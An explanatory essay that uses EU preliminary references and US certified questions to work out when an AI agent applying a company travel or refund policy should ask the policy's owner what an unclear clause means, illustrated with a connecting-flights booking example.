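# When an AI agent should ask a policy's owner what the policy means

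## AI agents, written policies and courts that ask other courts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for an organization, such as approving a refund or booking travel. Companies increasingly let agents apply written policies, which are often unclear. When a rule is unclear, an agent can act on its own interpretation or ask the person who has authority over the rule. Asking takes time and somebody's attention, but if the agent does not ask, its guess becomes the rule for that case, and perhaps for every similar case it handles afterwards.

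Courts have faced the same choice for decades. National courts in the European Union apply EU law, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over what that law means. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) therefore lets a national court pause a case and ask the CJEU a question, a procedure called a preliminary reference. In the United States, federal courts can send questions of state law to a state's highest court.

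Suppose a company's travel policy allows business class "on flights over eight hours", and an AI agent books the trips. One employee needs an eleven-hour nonstop flight, and the agent books business class because the clause has no other sensible reading. A colleague is going to a city with no nonstop service, so she will fly five hours, wait two hours and fly five more. If the agent counts each flight separately, neither exceeds eight hours and it books economy for €900. If it adds them up, she has ten hours in the air and it books business class for €3,400.

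That is policy ambiguity, meaning that the policy's wording or silence leaves more than one defensible reading for the case at hand. An agent has to check for it in each booking, because the same clause is clear for the nonstop passenger, and so policies cannot be sorted in advance into clear and unclear ones.

The person to ask is the policy owner, the person or office in an organization with authority to say what a written policy means and to change it. At the invented company, this is the head of travel, not the engineer who set up the agent, the traveller, or the traveller's manager, who may control a budget but cannot say what the clause means for the rest of the company. In a referral, whoever is deciding a case asks the body with authority over a rule what the rule means, but still decides the case. The authoritative answer is a ruling.

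### Meaning, fact, application and exception

An agent can be unsure about a booking without being unsure about the rule. If it doesn't know how long a flight takes, it has a question of fact, and checking the airline's timetable is better than asking the head of travel. Whether connecting flights count together is a question of meaning, which the timetable doesn't cover. If the head of travel rules that they do, adding five hours to five and comparing the total with eight is application, which the agent can do alone. An employee with a bad back who wants business class on a six-hour flight is asking for an exception, because she knows the clause excludes her and wants the company to depart from it.

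Questions of fact and questions of meaning can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a flight is scheduled to take seven hours and fifty minutes but usually lands half an hour late. Anyone can look up both numbers, but only the head of travel can tell the agent whether the clause refers to scheduled or actual time, so this is a question of meaning even though it looks like one of fact.

EU law draws the same boundaries. Under the CJEU's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016), a request must concern the interpretation or validity of EU law, not national law or disputed facts, and the national court applies the law to the case. Passalacqua and Costamagna observe in *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure* that the answer often nearly decides the case. In the travel example it decides the case completely, because only arithmetic remains once the head of travel has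 ruled on connecting flights. Separating interpretation from application is still worthwhile, because a ruling on connecting flights also serves the next traveller, unlike a decision about one woman's ticket.

"Validity" in that guidance is a separate question, whether the rule itself breaks a higher rule. A national court may reject an argument that an EU act is invalid, but it may not strike the act down on its own. Koen Lenaerts, the Court's President, attributes this limit to the need for uniformity and writes in *A Constructive Dialogue* (2026) that a court with such doubts should refer the matter and not review the act itself. Similarly, if a travel clause seems to contradict the company's agreement with its staff representatives, an agent has good reason to report the conflict but no authority to delete the clause.

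### What a referral is not

Agents already send people many kinds of messages, and most are not referrals. The table gives one line from the travel example for each kind.

| Message | Example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Referral, to the head of travel | "Do two connecting flights count together towards the eight hours?" | A meaning; the agent then makes the booking |
| Hand-off, to a human travel clerk | "Please take over this trip." | Nothing; the clerk decides the whole case |
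| Permission request, to the traveller's manager | "May I buy this €3,400 ticket?" | A yes or no for one purchase |
| Clarifying question, to the traveller | "Would you rather leave on Monday evening or Tuesday morning?" | A wish or a missing detail |
| Appeal, from the traveller to the head of travel | "The agent put me in economy. Please change that." | A new decision in place of the agent's |

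The permission request is the easiest to confuse with a referral, because both end in a short reply from a human. If the manager replies "yes", the agent cannot tell whether she thinks connecting flights count together, likes this employee, or had money left in the budget, so the reply doesn't help it apply the same clause to another traveller. A hand-off has the same weakness, and it also takes up a person's time on parts of the booking the agent could have handled. It is the right choice when the whole case is the problem, for instance when the facts are confused or the stakes are too high for a machine.

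A traveller who dislikes a decision can appeal it afterwards, whereas a referral is made beforehand by whoever has to decide. The CJEU holds that only the national court can initiate a referral, whether or not the parties want one. An agent might ask the traveller a clarifying question, such as whether she thinks the two flights should count together, but she has a stake in the answer and no authority to say what the clause means.

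### The Article 267 procedure, step by step

A recent case shows the steps. A.M., a Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch and live in the Netherlands, applied for a residence permit. The Dutch authorities refused it in October 2019 because he already held a permit in Spain. A district court ruled against him in March 2021, and he appealed to the Council of State, whose judgments in such cases cannot be appealed.

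The Council of State thought that EU case law already answered A.M.'s argument about his right to stay. But Dutch law let it dismiss an appeal like his in a couple of standard sentences, and it was unsure whether EU law allowed that when a party had raised a point of EU law. Courts of last instance, such as this one, must in principle refer such questions, while other courts may choose whether to. Either kind of court should wait until it can describe the facts and the legal problem in enough detail, and preferably until it has heard both sides.

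Then the national court drafts the question and normally pauses the case, as the Council of State did in December 2023. The national court may still order interim measures to protect the parties in the meantime. The Court has the request translated into all the official languages and sends it to every member state for comment. It therefore wants requests to be short, and suggests that about ten pages are often enough.

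The Court then rules on meaning. A.M., four governments and the European Commission submitted observations. The Court held a hearing in March 2025, and an Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide, gave her opinion that June. The judgment, the CJEU's *Remling* (2026), came on 24 March 2026, two years and three months after the request. It requires a court of last instance to explain specifically why it need not refer, which the standard sentences do not do. Where the Court has already settled the point, or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt, it can instead reply by a reasoned order without a hearing. Since 1 October 2024, according to the CJEU's *News@JNEU* (2024), the EU's General Court has heard references in six areas, including value added tax, customs classification and compensation for delayed air passengers. National courts still send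 every request to the Court of Justice, which sorts them.

Finally, the national court decides the case. After *Remling*, the Council of State still had to decide whether A.M. would get his permit. The Court in Luxembourg takes account of the facts that the national court reports, but it does not apply EU law to them. The *Stockholm General Report* (2023) links this to the structure of the EU, which has no federal-type court system and relies more on cooperation between courts than on hierarchy. Afterwards, the Court asks the national court for its final decision, to see how its answer was used. A company could copy that with very little effort by having the agent report to the head of travel what it booked based on the ruling.

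### Drafting the question

A bad question wastes the procedure. The current edition of the Court's guidance, the CJEU's *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024), lists what a request must contain besides the question itself:

- the subject of the dispute and the relevant facts, or at least the facts on which the question rests;
- the national rules that may apply, with any relevant case law;
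- the reasons for the national court's doubt, and how the EU provisions in question relate to those national rules.

If any of these is missing, the Court may decline to answer. In the training slides *Preliminary ruling references*, Düsterhaus (2025) adds from the same guidance that the referring court should identify each provision by its exact title and date, put its questions in a separate, clearly marked section, and word them so that a reader can understand them without the rest of the document.

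*Vade mecum* (Szpunar 2025), a model request by the First Advocate General of the Court of Justice, also gives relevance its own heading. In the example, a consumer has paid for goods that never arrived, and national law requires her to try mediation before she can sue. The national court explains that it cannot rule on her claim until it knows whether EU law permits that requirement. Its second question is whether it must disregard the requirement if EU law forbids it, so the Court of Justice can skip that question if EU law permits the requirement.

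One of his real examples, a case called *Alchaster*, is a warning against overloaded questions. The Irish Supreme Court had to decide whether to surrender a man to the United Kingdom on terrorism charges, although the rules on early release had become harsher after the alleged offences. Its question to the CJEU listed eight considerations in a single sentence, and the CJEU rewrote it. The new version asked, in substance, whether the Irish court must itself assess the risk that surrender would breach the man's rights, when it had already ruled out a parallel breach by relying on general guarantees. That version is still long, but a reader can see what depends on the answer. A policy owner reading messages between meetings will have less patience with an overloaded question than the CJEU did.

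For the travel agent, "Can she fly business?" asks the head of travel to decide the case. "What does 'flight' mean?" is too broad, and invites an answer that does not help with this booking. In the court's form, the question might look like this:

> Does "flights over eight hours" in section 4 of the travel policy (version of 1 March) include two connecting flights on one ticket that are each under eight hours but have a combined flying time above eight hours? The provision reads, "Employees may book business class on flights over eight hours." The policy does not define "flight" or mention connections. This trip consists of two five-hour flights with a two-hour layover, and no airline flies the route nonstop. Neither flight is long enough on its own, but together they keep the traveller in the air for ten hours, nearly as long as the eleven-hour nonstop flights that already qualify. The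 answer decides between an economy ticket at €900 and a business ticket at €3,400. I propose counting each flight separately, because the clause refers to flights, not journeys. I need an answer by Thursday at 17:00, when the airline releases the reserved fare.

The agent's question leaves out the traveller's name. The CJEU asks national courts to anonymize their requests to protect personal data. Inside a company, leaving out names would also let the head of travel rule on the clause without knowing whether the seat is for a friend or for the chief executive.

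The proposed answer is optional. The Court allows national courts to give their own view, which it considers especially useful in urgent cases, and Petrić (2024) notes that some courts do so. A proposed answer helps an agent because a busy policy owner can simply reply "agreed". But she may agree without thinking, which would give the agent's guess her authority. Setting out the rival reading fairly under "Doubt" offers some protection against this.

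The courts' timing rules also carry over to agents. An agent that asks before it has checked for nonstop flights, or before the traveller has fixed her dates, may get a ruling it does not need. If the trip is cancelled, the agent should withdraw the question, just as a national court must tell the CJEU when the parties settle. If three employees are waiting on the same point, one question should cover all three. The CJEU recommends joining similar cases in a single request, so that it can still answer if one of them drops out.

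### Certified questions in the United States

American federal courts often decide disputes under state law, which each state's highest court has final authority to interpret. When the state's law is unsettled, a federal court can predict how the state court would rule. This is called an Erie guess, after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, the 1938 Supreme Court decision that requires federal courts to follow state law in such cases. The federal court can instead send the state's highest court a certified question, wait for the answer and apply it. If the state court declines to answer, the federal court has to make its own prediction. The criteria for certifying a question vary from state to state and from court to court.

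### How far a policy owner resembles a court

These procedures suit the problem because they also deal with a rule that has one owner and many deciders, who may come to apply it differently. According to Lenaerts, a ruling has authority beyond the case that prompted it, in all other cases where a national court must apply the same provision. The duty to refer exists partly to prevent any one country from developing case law that conflicts with EU law. An AI travel agent that counts flights one by one without asking would build up its own practice in much the same way with each booking, and a refund agent in the same company might read its own eight-hour limit differently. Courts have also had to decide when a question is not worth referring. The preliminary reference is slow and burdensome, and Passalacqua and Costamagna report that national courts use it sparingly for that reason.

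The comparison fails first on independence. Under EU law, only a court or tribunal can refer a question, and a body must be independent to qualify as one. According to Lenaerts, judges must have no interest in the outcome beyond the strict application of the law, and the state must shield them from outside pressure. In one of his examples, a Romanian council for procurement disputes qualified although it is outside the ordinary courts. Its members are chosen by open competition and can be disciplined only in exceptional cases. A head of travel would not qualify, because she answers for the travel budget, her boss can overrule her, and she saves €2,500 each time she reads the clause narrowly. The agent would not qualify either, because the company that pays for the ticket also configures the agent.

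The head of travel's ruling still carries authority because the company put her in charge of the policy, and nobody expects her to be neutral about it. But her ruling settles only what the policy means. It cannot take away a right the traveller has under an employment contract or the law, and the traveller needs a route of appeal that someone else decides.

A policy owner can also answer informally. *Remling* took 27 months, while a message to the head of travel may take ten minutes. An agent therefore has less reason than a court to be reluctant to ask, at least until there are so many questions that the head of travel stops reading them. But an informal answer may be too loose to use again. "Sure, go ahead" permits only one booking, so the agent should ask for a ruling, such as "Connecting flights on one ticket count together", and store it where other agents can find it.

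The largest difference is that the head of travel can rewrite the rule, whereas the CJEU interprets a directive and leaves any change to the legislature. The CJEU also refuses to give opinions on "general or hypothetical questions", but the head of travel, when asked about ten hours of flying, can settle a case that nobody has brought to her, such as two flights of three and a half hours with a two-hour layover, where the answer depends on whether the layover counts. She can then replace the clause with "on journeys with more than eight hours of scheduled flying time".

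The agent needs to know whether the policy's owner has interpreted the policy or amended it. The CJEU's interpretation of a provision normally applies from the day the provision took effect, because the Court is declaring what the provision has always meant. An amendment normally applies only from the day it takes effect. An employee who crossed an ocean in economy last month on two five-hour flights has grounds for complaint if the head of travel rules that connecting flights have always counted together, but not if she changes the clause from today.

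## Whether asking is a duty or a choice

Article 267 allowed the district court that first heard A.M.'s case to interpret EU law without asking the Court of Justice. A.M. criticised it on appeal for not asking, because Dutch courts disagreed about who has to prove what in cases like his. The Council of State did not have that choice, because under the article lower courts "may" request a ruling but a court of last instance "shall bring the matter before the Court".

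Bobek (2021) points out in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* that the Treaty contains no exceptions to the duty of a court of last instance to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The Court created three exceptions, so such a court need not refer a question that cannot affect the outcome, that the Court has already answered, or whose answer is obvious. US federal courts have no comparable duty and choose whether to certify a question.

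### Why the duty falls on the last court

Bobek separates two purposes of the procedure. One is to help a judge decide the case before her, and for that purpose asking can be optional, since she knows best whether she needs help. The other is to stop any one country's case law from departing from EU law, which explains the duty to ask. The Court of Justice gave this reason for the duty in *Hoffmann-La Roche* (107/76), a 1977 case from the higher regional court in Karlsruhe.

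If a district court misreads a directive, the losing party can appeal, but no higher national court can correct a supreme court's misreading, and the country's lower courts will probably follow it. Importers in one state may then pay a charge that importers in a neighbouring state do not, under the same directive.

The duty to ask therefore depends little on competence. A country's supreme court judges are probably among its best readers of EU law, but they are the ones who have to ask, because their mistakes have the widest effect. If the same reasoning holds for AI agents, a company cannot excuse an agent from asking just because its model interprets policies well.

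The duty does not depend on a party spotting the problem. In *Remling*, the CJEU recalled that a national court can also raise a question on its own initiative. An agent has even more reason to look for doubts itself, because a traveller who receives an economy ticket may never have read section 4 of the travel policy.

Bobek thinks the Court has never quite followed its own reasoning, because the duty concerns the case law of a whole country but the exception for obvious answers depends mostly on whether one judge has doubts about one case. He wanted the duty to depend on whether a question matters for uniform interpretation, and he called checking the correct application of the law in every individual case "a very tall order". The French government also wanted to exclude questions of application from the duty. The Court kept the three exceptions, as *Remling* confirms. Bobek's distinction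 between interpretation and application is still useful for a company, since a duty to ask what "flights over eight hours" means is much lighter than a duty to have every booking checked.

### Which decision is the last one

It isn't always clear which court is last. In Sweden, a party can appeal to the supreme court, but that court agrees to hear the appeal only if the case matters as guidance on how to apply the law or there are special grounds. An appeal court therefore cannot know whether its judgment will be final.

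*Proceedings of the Court of Justice in 2002* (Rodríguez Iglesias) reports that in *Lyckeskog* (C-99/00) the Court held that the Swedish appeal court was not a court of last instance, because the parties could still challenge its decision, even though they needed the supreme court's permission. If a question of EU law arose, the supreme court would have to refer it to the Court of Justice, either when considering admissibility or later.

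So the duty to ask depends on whether someone can challenge the decision in this case, not on how senior the court is. Where national law allows no appeal over a small sum, a local court is the last instance for that claim. An agent's position can change in the same way from one booking to the next. If a company lets employees appeal only when more than €500 is at stake, its AI travel agent's decision is final for a €300 hotel bill but not for the €2,500 difference between economy and business class.

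A complaints address is not enough to free a company's agent from any duty to ask. In *Lyckeskog*, the Swedish appeal court was free to decide alone because the duty passed to the court above it. If a clerk on the travel desk answers complaints by rereading the clause and sending a standard reply, the clerk has the last word and should be the one to ask the head of travel. If a second AI agent running on the same model handles the complaints, the traveller may get the same reading twice.

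### When an agent thinks the rule itself is invalid

Even the lowest court has a duty to ask about one kind of question. The Court of Justice's *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) concerned binoculars made in East Germany. Foto-Frost, a West German importer, bought them from companies in Denmark and the United Kingdom in 1980 and 1981, and customs officers let them in free of duty because of their German origin. The principal customs office in Lübeck later decided that duty was payable. It thought that Foto-Frost had acted in good faith and should not have to pay, but only the European Commission could waive more than 2,000 ECU, the European unit of account at the time. The Commission refused, which left Foto-Frost with a bill for more than 64,000 German marks.

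The Finance Court in Hamburg believed that the Commission's decision was invalid, and asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could declare it invalid. Advocate General G. F. Mancini called this one of the thorniest issues the Court had ever faced. At least ten national judgments had accepted such a power in some form, seven of them without restriction.

The arguments for those judgments were good. The Treaty treats interpretation and validity alike and says that lower courts "may" refer both, which suggests that they may also decide both. The earlier coal and steel treaty reserved validity to the Court, and the drafters did not copy that rule. A lower court's finding would affect only the case before it, a party could appeal, and the court of last resort would have to refer the question. Letting lower courts decide would also mean far fewer questions for the Court. Mancini found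 these arguments attractive but still recommended against giving lower courts the power, with one exception.

The Court of Justice followed him on the main point, so a national court can uphold an EU act but not strike it down. Upholding an act leaves it in force for everyone, but disagreement between courts over whether an act is valid would endanger the unity of EU law. The Court added that it is better placed to judge validity because the institution that adopted the act can take part in its proceedings and defend it.

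The Hamburg judges turned out to be right. The Commission admitted that Foto-Frost had completed its customs declaration correctly, and the Court found that a trading company could not reasonably have detected an error on a point that specialist judges were unsure about. It declared the Commission's decision invalid. The Hamburg court had no power to do this itself, even though it was right. Bobek notes that the three exceptions do not apply to questions of validity, so a national court must refer even an obvious defect to the Court in Luxembourg.

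Suppose the travel policy requires employees to take the first flight home after their last meeting, but the company's agreement with its staff representatives forbids travel between midnight and 6 a.m., and the first flight leaves at 1:30 a.m. An agent can compare the two texts and book if they do not conflict. If they do, it should not treat the travel clause as repealed for every employee, because there may be a side agreement exempting volunteers that the agent has never seen and the head of travel can produce at once. But she owns only the travel policy, so the agent should ask someone with authority over both texts, and the legal department if the conflict is with the law.

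The parallel has a limit. Mancini's opinion quotes an earlier judgment that an EU regulation is presumed valid until a competent court finds otherwise, but a company policy has no such presumption when it conflicts with the law. An agent that has good reason to think a clause would make it break the law should not follow the clause while it waits for an answer. *Foto-Frost* leaves some room for this, since the Court said that its rule might need qualifying for interim measures, and the Hamburg court had already suspended the demand for payment while the dispute continued. Likewise, the agent can hold back one booking and let others decide what happens to the clause.

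### Does an unreviewed agent have a duty to ask?

The rule for courts of last instance suggests an argument about agents:

1. Whoever decides a case has a duty to ask what an unclear rule means if nobody will correct the reading afterwards.
2. Nobody reviews many of the decisions that AI agents make, and one deployed model may repeat its reading across thousands of cases.
3. An agent in that position therefore has a duty to ask.

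Thousands of cases is a modest number. The immigration chamber of the Dutch Council of State issued 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023. A refund agent at a large retailer could handle more cases than that in weeks.

EU law mostly supports linking the duty to ask to whether a decision can be corrected later. *Foto-Frost* shows that a duty can also rest on authority alone, since the Hamburg court had to refer even though a higher court could have corrected it. *Hoffmann-La Roche* adds a qualification that suits agents well. The Karlsruhe court was hearing an application for an interim order, and nobody could appeal its decision. The Court of Justice held that such a court need not refer if each party can still have the question reopened in full proceedings.

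An agent has a weaker duty to ask when its decision is reversible, provided that someone can and will reverse it. If the agent books a refundable economy ticket on Monday and the head of travel can answer before Thursday, little is lost by booking first. A refund that the company wrongly refused can still be paid next month, but only if somebody goes back to the file. Money wrongly paid out is harder to recover, and a ten-hour flight in economy can't be undone once the traveller has taken it.

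The comparison with courts is weaker on how mistakes spread. A supreme court's misreading spreads because other courts follow its judgments. Nobody treats a hotel booking as a precedent, so an agent's misreading spreads through repetition instead. When one human clerk misreads a clause, the clerk at the next desk may read it correctly, and the mismatch gives the company a chance to notice. Agents that share a model and instructions are more likely to make the same mistake everywhere, though models differ and the same model may not always give the same answer. If a clause comes up once a year, there is no regular practice that could go wrong, and the *Hoffmann-La Roche* reason for a duty hardly applies.

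Whether anybody corrects an agent's reading of a policy afterwards depends on the company. Complaints correct some readings, but they tend to expose those that are too strict and miss those that are too generous. An employee put in economy may complain, while a colleague who got business class on a doubtful reading has no reason to. Even people who lose out can complain effectively only if they learn that a doubtful clause decided their case, and many will assume that the rule was clear and went against them.

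Audits are better at catching generous mistakes, and they are more likely to catch a mistake that is repeated. Suppose a refund agent decides 2,000 claims a month, 60 of them under one unclear clause, and auditors recheck a random 5% of all claims. They can expect to see three of the 60, and they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the clause comes up only five times a month, that chance falls to about 23%. But an auditor who checks only the arithmetic will miss the doubtful reading, and one who notices it usually corrects it only for future claims. The 57 customers whose claims were not rechecked keep the decisions they got unless the company reopens their claims.

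The argument for a duty to ask also assumes that the organization wants each policy to have a single meaning. The EU wants this for its laws, but a company may not. A policy that lets employees claim "a reasonable dinner" may be vague on purpose, so that the office in Oslo can allow more than the office in Lisbon. Asking the policy owner for a definition would then defeat her purpose.

An owner who lets forty local managers read a policy differently has not agreed to let one agent apply a single reading in all forty offices. If the managers have discretion, the agent should leave the decision to them. The agent cannot infer from vague wording that the owner accepts different readings, because the wording may only reflect careless drafting. When the agent can't tell, it can ask the owner whether she wants one answer for everybody, and her reply will settle many later cases.

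The argument therefore supports a duty to ask when an agent makes a particular kind of decision, not whenever its work goes unreviewed. The duty is strongest where the same reading will be applied repeatedly, the people affected are unlikely to get it corrected, and the owner wants the policy to have one meaning. A refund agent interpreting a common clause on small purchases often meets these conditions. A company that dislikes the duty can remove its basis by appointing a reviewer who sees the doubtful readings and can take them to the policy owner.

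Such a duty is also less of a burden than "thousands of cases" suggests. The agent can reuse a ruling, so the number of questions depends on the number of unclear clauses. One question to the head of travel takes the same effort whether it settles two bookings or two thousand, which favours a duty to ask about unclear clauses that come up often over case-by-case judgment.

A duty still needs someone to enforce it. Bobek compares the EU duty to a sleeping dog that everyone prefers to leave undisturbed, and thinks the system works only because no court applies the exceptions to the letter. Unlike the CJEU, a company can program its booking system to hold every ticket under a listed clause until the head of travel has ruled. This works only for clauses that somebody has already recognised as unclear. For other clauses, the duty depends on the agent noticing the doubt, and an agent that sees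 only one reading will book the ticket without asking.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two companies that build the models have written guidance on when to ask, and neither has set a duty like the one in Article 267. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It warns that stopping to wait for a human during long autonomous tasks can take a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic wants more caution before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It generally prefers judgment to strict rules and keeps absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms, which does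 not include misreading a policy.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its editions of late 2025, also leaves the decision to the model's judgment. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the time it would take to clear up the doubt. In ordinary cases it should lean towards proceeding and stating its assumptions, but be readier to check first when a mistake would be serious. Both companies revise these documents, so anyone deploying an agent should check the current edition.

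This guidance suits a single task better than a policy that an agent applies all day. A wrong assumption about one €40 refund does little harm, so an agent that weighs each refund separately may never ask, even though it applies the same reading to thousands of them. The guidance is also mainly about what the person giving the instructions wants, and that person is often not the policy owner. A company that wants its agent to ask the policy owner has to put that duty in the agent's instructions, name the owner, and say which decisions it covers.

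## Questions that do not affect the outcome or already have an answer

The three exceptions to the duty to refer are called the CILFIT exceptions, after an Italian textile firm. CILFIT and other firms had paid a health inspection levy on imported wool and argued that a European regulation forbade the levy. The Ministry of Health replied that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that Italy's Court of Cassation had no need to ask the Court of Justice. The Court of Cassation still made a referral, to ask whether it had to refer every question of interpretation or only those that left a reasonable doubt.

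The exceptions come from the Court of Justice's later judgment in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982). An AI agent should check whether a question affects the outcome and whether it already has an answer before considering whether a reading is obvious, because neither of those checks requires it to decide which reading of the policy is right.

### When no answer would change the result

A question is irrelevant if its answer, whatever it is, "can in no way affect the outcome of the case". Courts of last instance judge this for themselves, as lower courts do. A party cannot create a duty to refer just by claiming that the case raises a question of EU law. Similarly, a traveller who tells the agent to check with the head of travel has not shown that the answer would affect the outcome.

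An agent can test relevance in three steps:

1. List the defensible readings of the clause.
2. Work out the action under each reading, on the facts of this case.
3. If every reading leads to the same action, take it. If the actions differ, look for an earlier ruling, and ask the policy owner if there is none.

The clause on "flights over eight hours" has at least three readings. The agent could count each flight separately, add up the flying time, or count the whole journey including layovers.

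| Trip | Each flight separately | Total flying time | Whole journey | Question for the head of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven-hour nonstop flight | 11 hours, business | 11 hours, business | 11 hours, business | None |
| Two three-hour flights, one-hour layover | 3 hours, economy | 6 hours, economy | 7 hours, economy | None |
| Two five-hour flights, two-hour layover | 5 hours, economy | 10 hours, business | 12 hours, business | Do connecting flights count together? |
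| Two flights of three and a half hours, two-hour layover | 3.5 hours, economy | 7 hours, economy | 9 hours, business | Does the layover count? |

The comparison also narrows the question. If connecting flights count together, the traveller with two five-hour flights gets business class whether or not the layover counts, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the layover.

If she would rather fly economy, the agent has nothing to ask, because under the clause employees "may" book business class, which allows economy under every reading. The same is true if business class is sold out. But the agent has to compare everything that follows from the booking, not just the seat. If the company pays €200 to employees who give up a business seat, whether she gets the money depends on what the clause means, so the agent has a reason to ask. The agent also shouldn't talk her into economy to avoid asking,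 since she may be giving up something the policy allows her.

This check can fail if the agent misses a reading. An agent that thought of only the first two would put the traveller with two flights of three and a half hours in economy without noticing any question. The legal test is stricter because it requires that no possible answer could change the outcome. For a clause with a single threshold, the agent can come closer to meeting it by working out the lowest and highest number of hours that any defensible reading would count. If both are above eight, or neither is, the readings in between cannot change the result. The agent still has to judge which readings are defensible, including whether anyone could seriously count the taxi to the airport.

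Sometimes another rule decides the case first. *CJEU Clarifies Duty to Refer for National Last Instance Courts* (Wahl, 2021) summarises *Consorzio Italian Management*, a judgment from that year under which a national court can refrain from making a new reference to the CJEU if national procedural law makes the parties' arguments inadmissible. Likewise, if a company rejects all claims for expenses more than 90 days old, an agent handling a claim for a dinner a year ago does not need to know whether "a reasonable dinner" includes wine.

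A doubt about the policy is worth logging even if it doesn't affect the current booking. If the same doubt comes up in ten bookings, the head of travel may want to settle it before it affects one.

### When the policy owner has already answered

Lawyers call a provision that the Court of Justice has already interpreted an acte éclairé, French for "clarified act". The exception dates from a 1963 case in which three companies were challenging Dutch import duties, which they argued had risen in breach of the Treaty. The Tariefcommissie, the Dutch court of last instance for tax cases, asked the Court of Justice whether the Treaty gave importers rights that courts must protect, and whether the change in duties was an unlawful increase or only a reasonable alteration.

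The Tariefcommissie had already asked the same two questions in *Van Gend en Loos* (Case 26/62). In *Opinion of Mr Advocate-General M. Lagrange*, Advocate General Lagrange (1963) observed that the new cases had arrived "in exactly the same circumstances". By then the Court had answered the questions, on 5 February 1963, and the European Commission urged it to dismiss the new requests as pointless.

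The Court of Justice refused. Its judgment seven weeks later, *Da Costa en Schaake NV and Others/Nederlandse Belastingadministratie* (1963), separates the duty to ask from the right to ask. An earlier ruling can remove the duty, especially when the new question is "materially identical" to the old one, but any national court may still ask again. The Court therefore gave a judgment, but because nobody had presented any new factor, it referred the Tariefcommissie to the earlier ruling.

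The three cases involved quite different goods but raised identical questions. A second traveller who flies two five-hour legs to another city therefore raises no new question for the travel agent.

In *CILFIT*, the Court of Justice held that a national court can also be released from its duty to refer a question when the Court's earlier decisions have dealt with the point of law. This applies whatever kind of proceedings led to those decisions, and even if the questions are not strictly identical. It is harder to judge whether earlier decisions have dealt with a point than whether two questions are identical, and a national court may have to explain more when it relies on this exception.

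Suppose the head of travel has ruled that "connecting flights on one ticket count together towards the eight hours". The next traveller takes three flights of three hours each on one ticket. Nobody has asked about three flights before, but the ruling settles the point, because she could answer by repeating it.

Another traveller takes a three-hour train to the airport and then a six-hour flight, both on one ticket that the airline sells. If the train counts, she travels for nine hours and may fly business class. The words of the ruling cover only flights, so the agent needs to know why the head of travel decided as she did:

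- If her reason was that hours in the air are what tire people, the train does not count, and the agent can book economy without asking.
- If her reason was that long travelling days tire people, it favours counting the train. But the clause refers to "flights", and she has never had to decide whether that word can stretch to a train. The agent should ask.
- If she gave no reason, the agent should also ask.

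EU courts read rulings in a similar way. Lenaerts, Gutman and Nowak (2023) explain in *Preliminary Rulings on the Interpretation of Union Law* that the Court's reasoning is binding along with its formal answer, because the answer has to be understood in light of the reasons for it.

### Whom a ruling binds

A preliminary ruling binds the national court that asked for it and any court that later hears the same case, for instance on appeal. It also has authority over all other national courts. Lenaerts and colleagues explain this partly by noting that the Court's interpretation adds no new rule, so it binds wherever the provision does. Scholars have long debated this wider effect, which may sometimes reach only similar cases.

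Lenaerts and colleagues write that a court is justified in asking again if it has trouble understanding or applying the ruling, a new question of law, or new considerations that might lead to a different answer. It may not use a second reference to contest the validity of the first ruling or to check that it has applied the ruling correctly. An agent needs the same restraint, because if it sends every booking back to the head of travel for confirmation, she ends up deciding the cases herself.

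An earlier ruling in a case does not settle every later doubt in it. In *Consorzio Italian Management*, as Wahl reports, the Italian court had already referred questions to the CJEU once when the parties asked it to send more. The CJEU held that the duty to refer continues if the first ruling leaves open a question that the court needs to resolve. Similarly, if the head of travel has ruled on connecting flights and the traveller then decides to stay overnight between them, the agent may need a second ruling for the same ticket.

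When an earlier ruling seems to answer a new request, the Court's Registrar writes to the national court to point this out and ask whether it still wants an answer. Often the national court withdraws the question. A company could automate this check by searching its stored rulings before a question reaches the policy owner. The agent should still be able to insist on an answer, as a national court can, because a search may match two questions that are worded alike but differ in substance.

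### What an agent must know about an earlier answer

An agent cannot use the recorded answer "Yes, they count" if it does not know what "they" refers to. Each item in a usable record prevents a particular mistake.

| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do connecting flights count together towards the eight hours in section 4? | Reusing an answer to a different question |
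| Answer and reason | Yes, because hours in the air are what tire people | Guessing how the answer applies to a train |
| Who gave it | Head of travel | Treating a manager's approval as a ruling |
| Scope | All employees; flights on one ticket | Extending it to separately booked flights |
| Date | 12 March | Overlooking a later answer |
| Policy version | 1 March | Applying it to a clause that the owner has since rewritten |

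An answer can apply from before the date it is given, as the Court's rulings normally do. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, the Court limits this only in exceptional cases, when the people concerned acted in good faith and the ruling would otherwise risk serious difficulties. A head of travel who does not want to reopen hundreds of old bookings should state a starting date in her ruling, because the agent cannot infer one.

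*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by researchers at Columbia University, that stores answers for reuse. Its agent organises a university seminar series by emailing speakers and filling dates, guided by written policies in ordinary language. The paper's example is an invented PhD student, Lee. A professor asks to speak by Zoom, which none of Lee's policies mentions. The system flags the gap and asks Lee whether to allow Zoom or insist on a visit. He types "Zoom is allowed." The system then adds a rule that allows Zoom when speakers ask for it, so it can handle the next such request without asking him.

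That saves Lee a question, but the new rule is broader than the case he was asked about. He may have been willing to make an exception for a professor but still want a PhD student to come in person. A company's head of travel would face the same risk if an agent turned her reply about one trip into a rule for every employee. The agent could avoid this by showing her the proposed rule and its scope before storing it.

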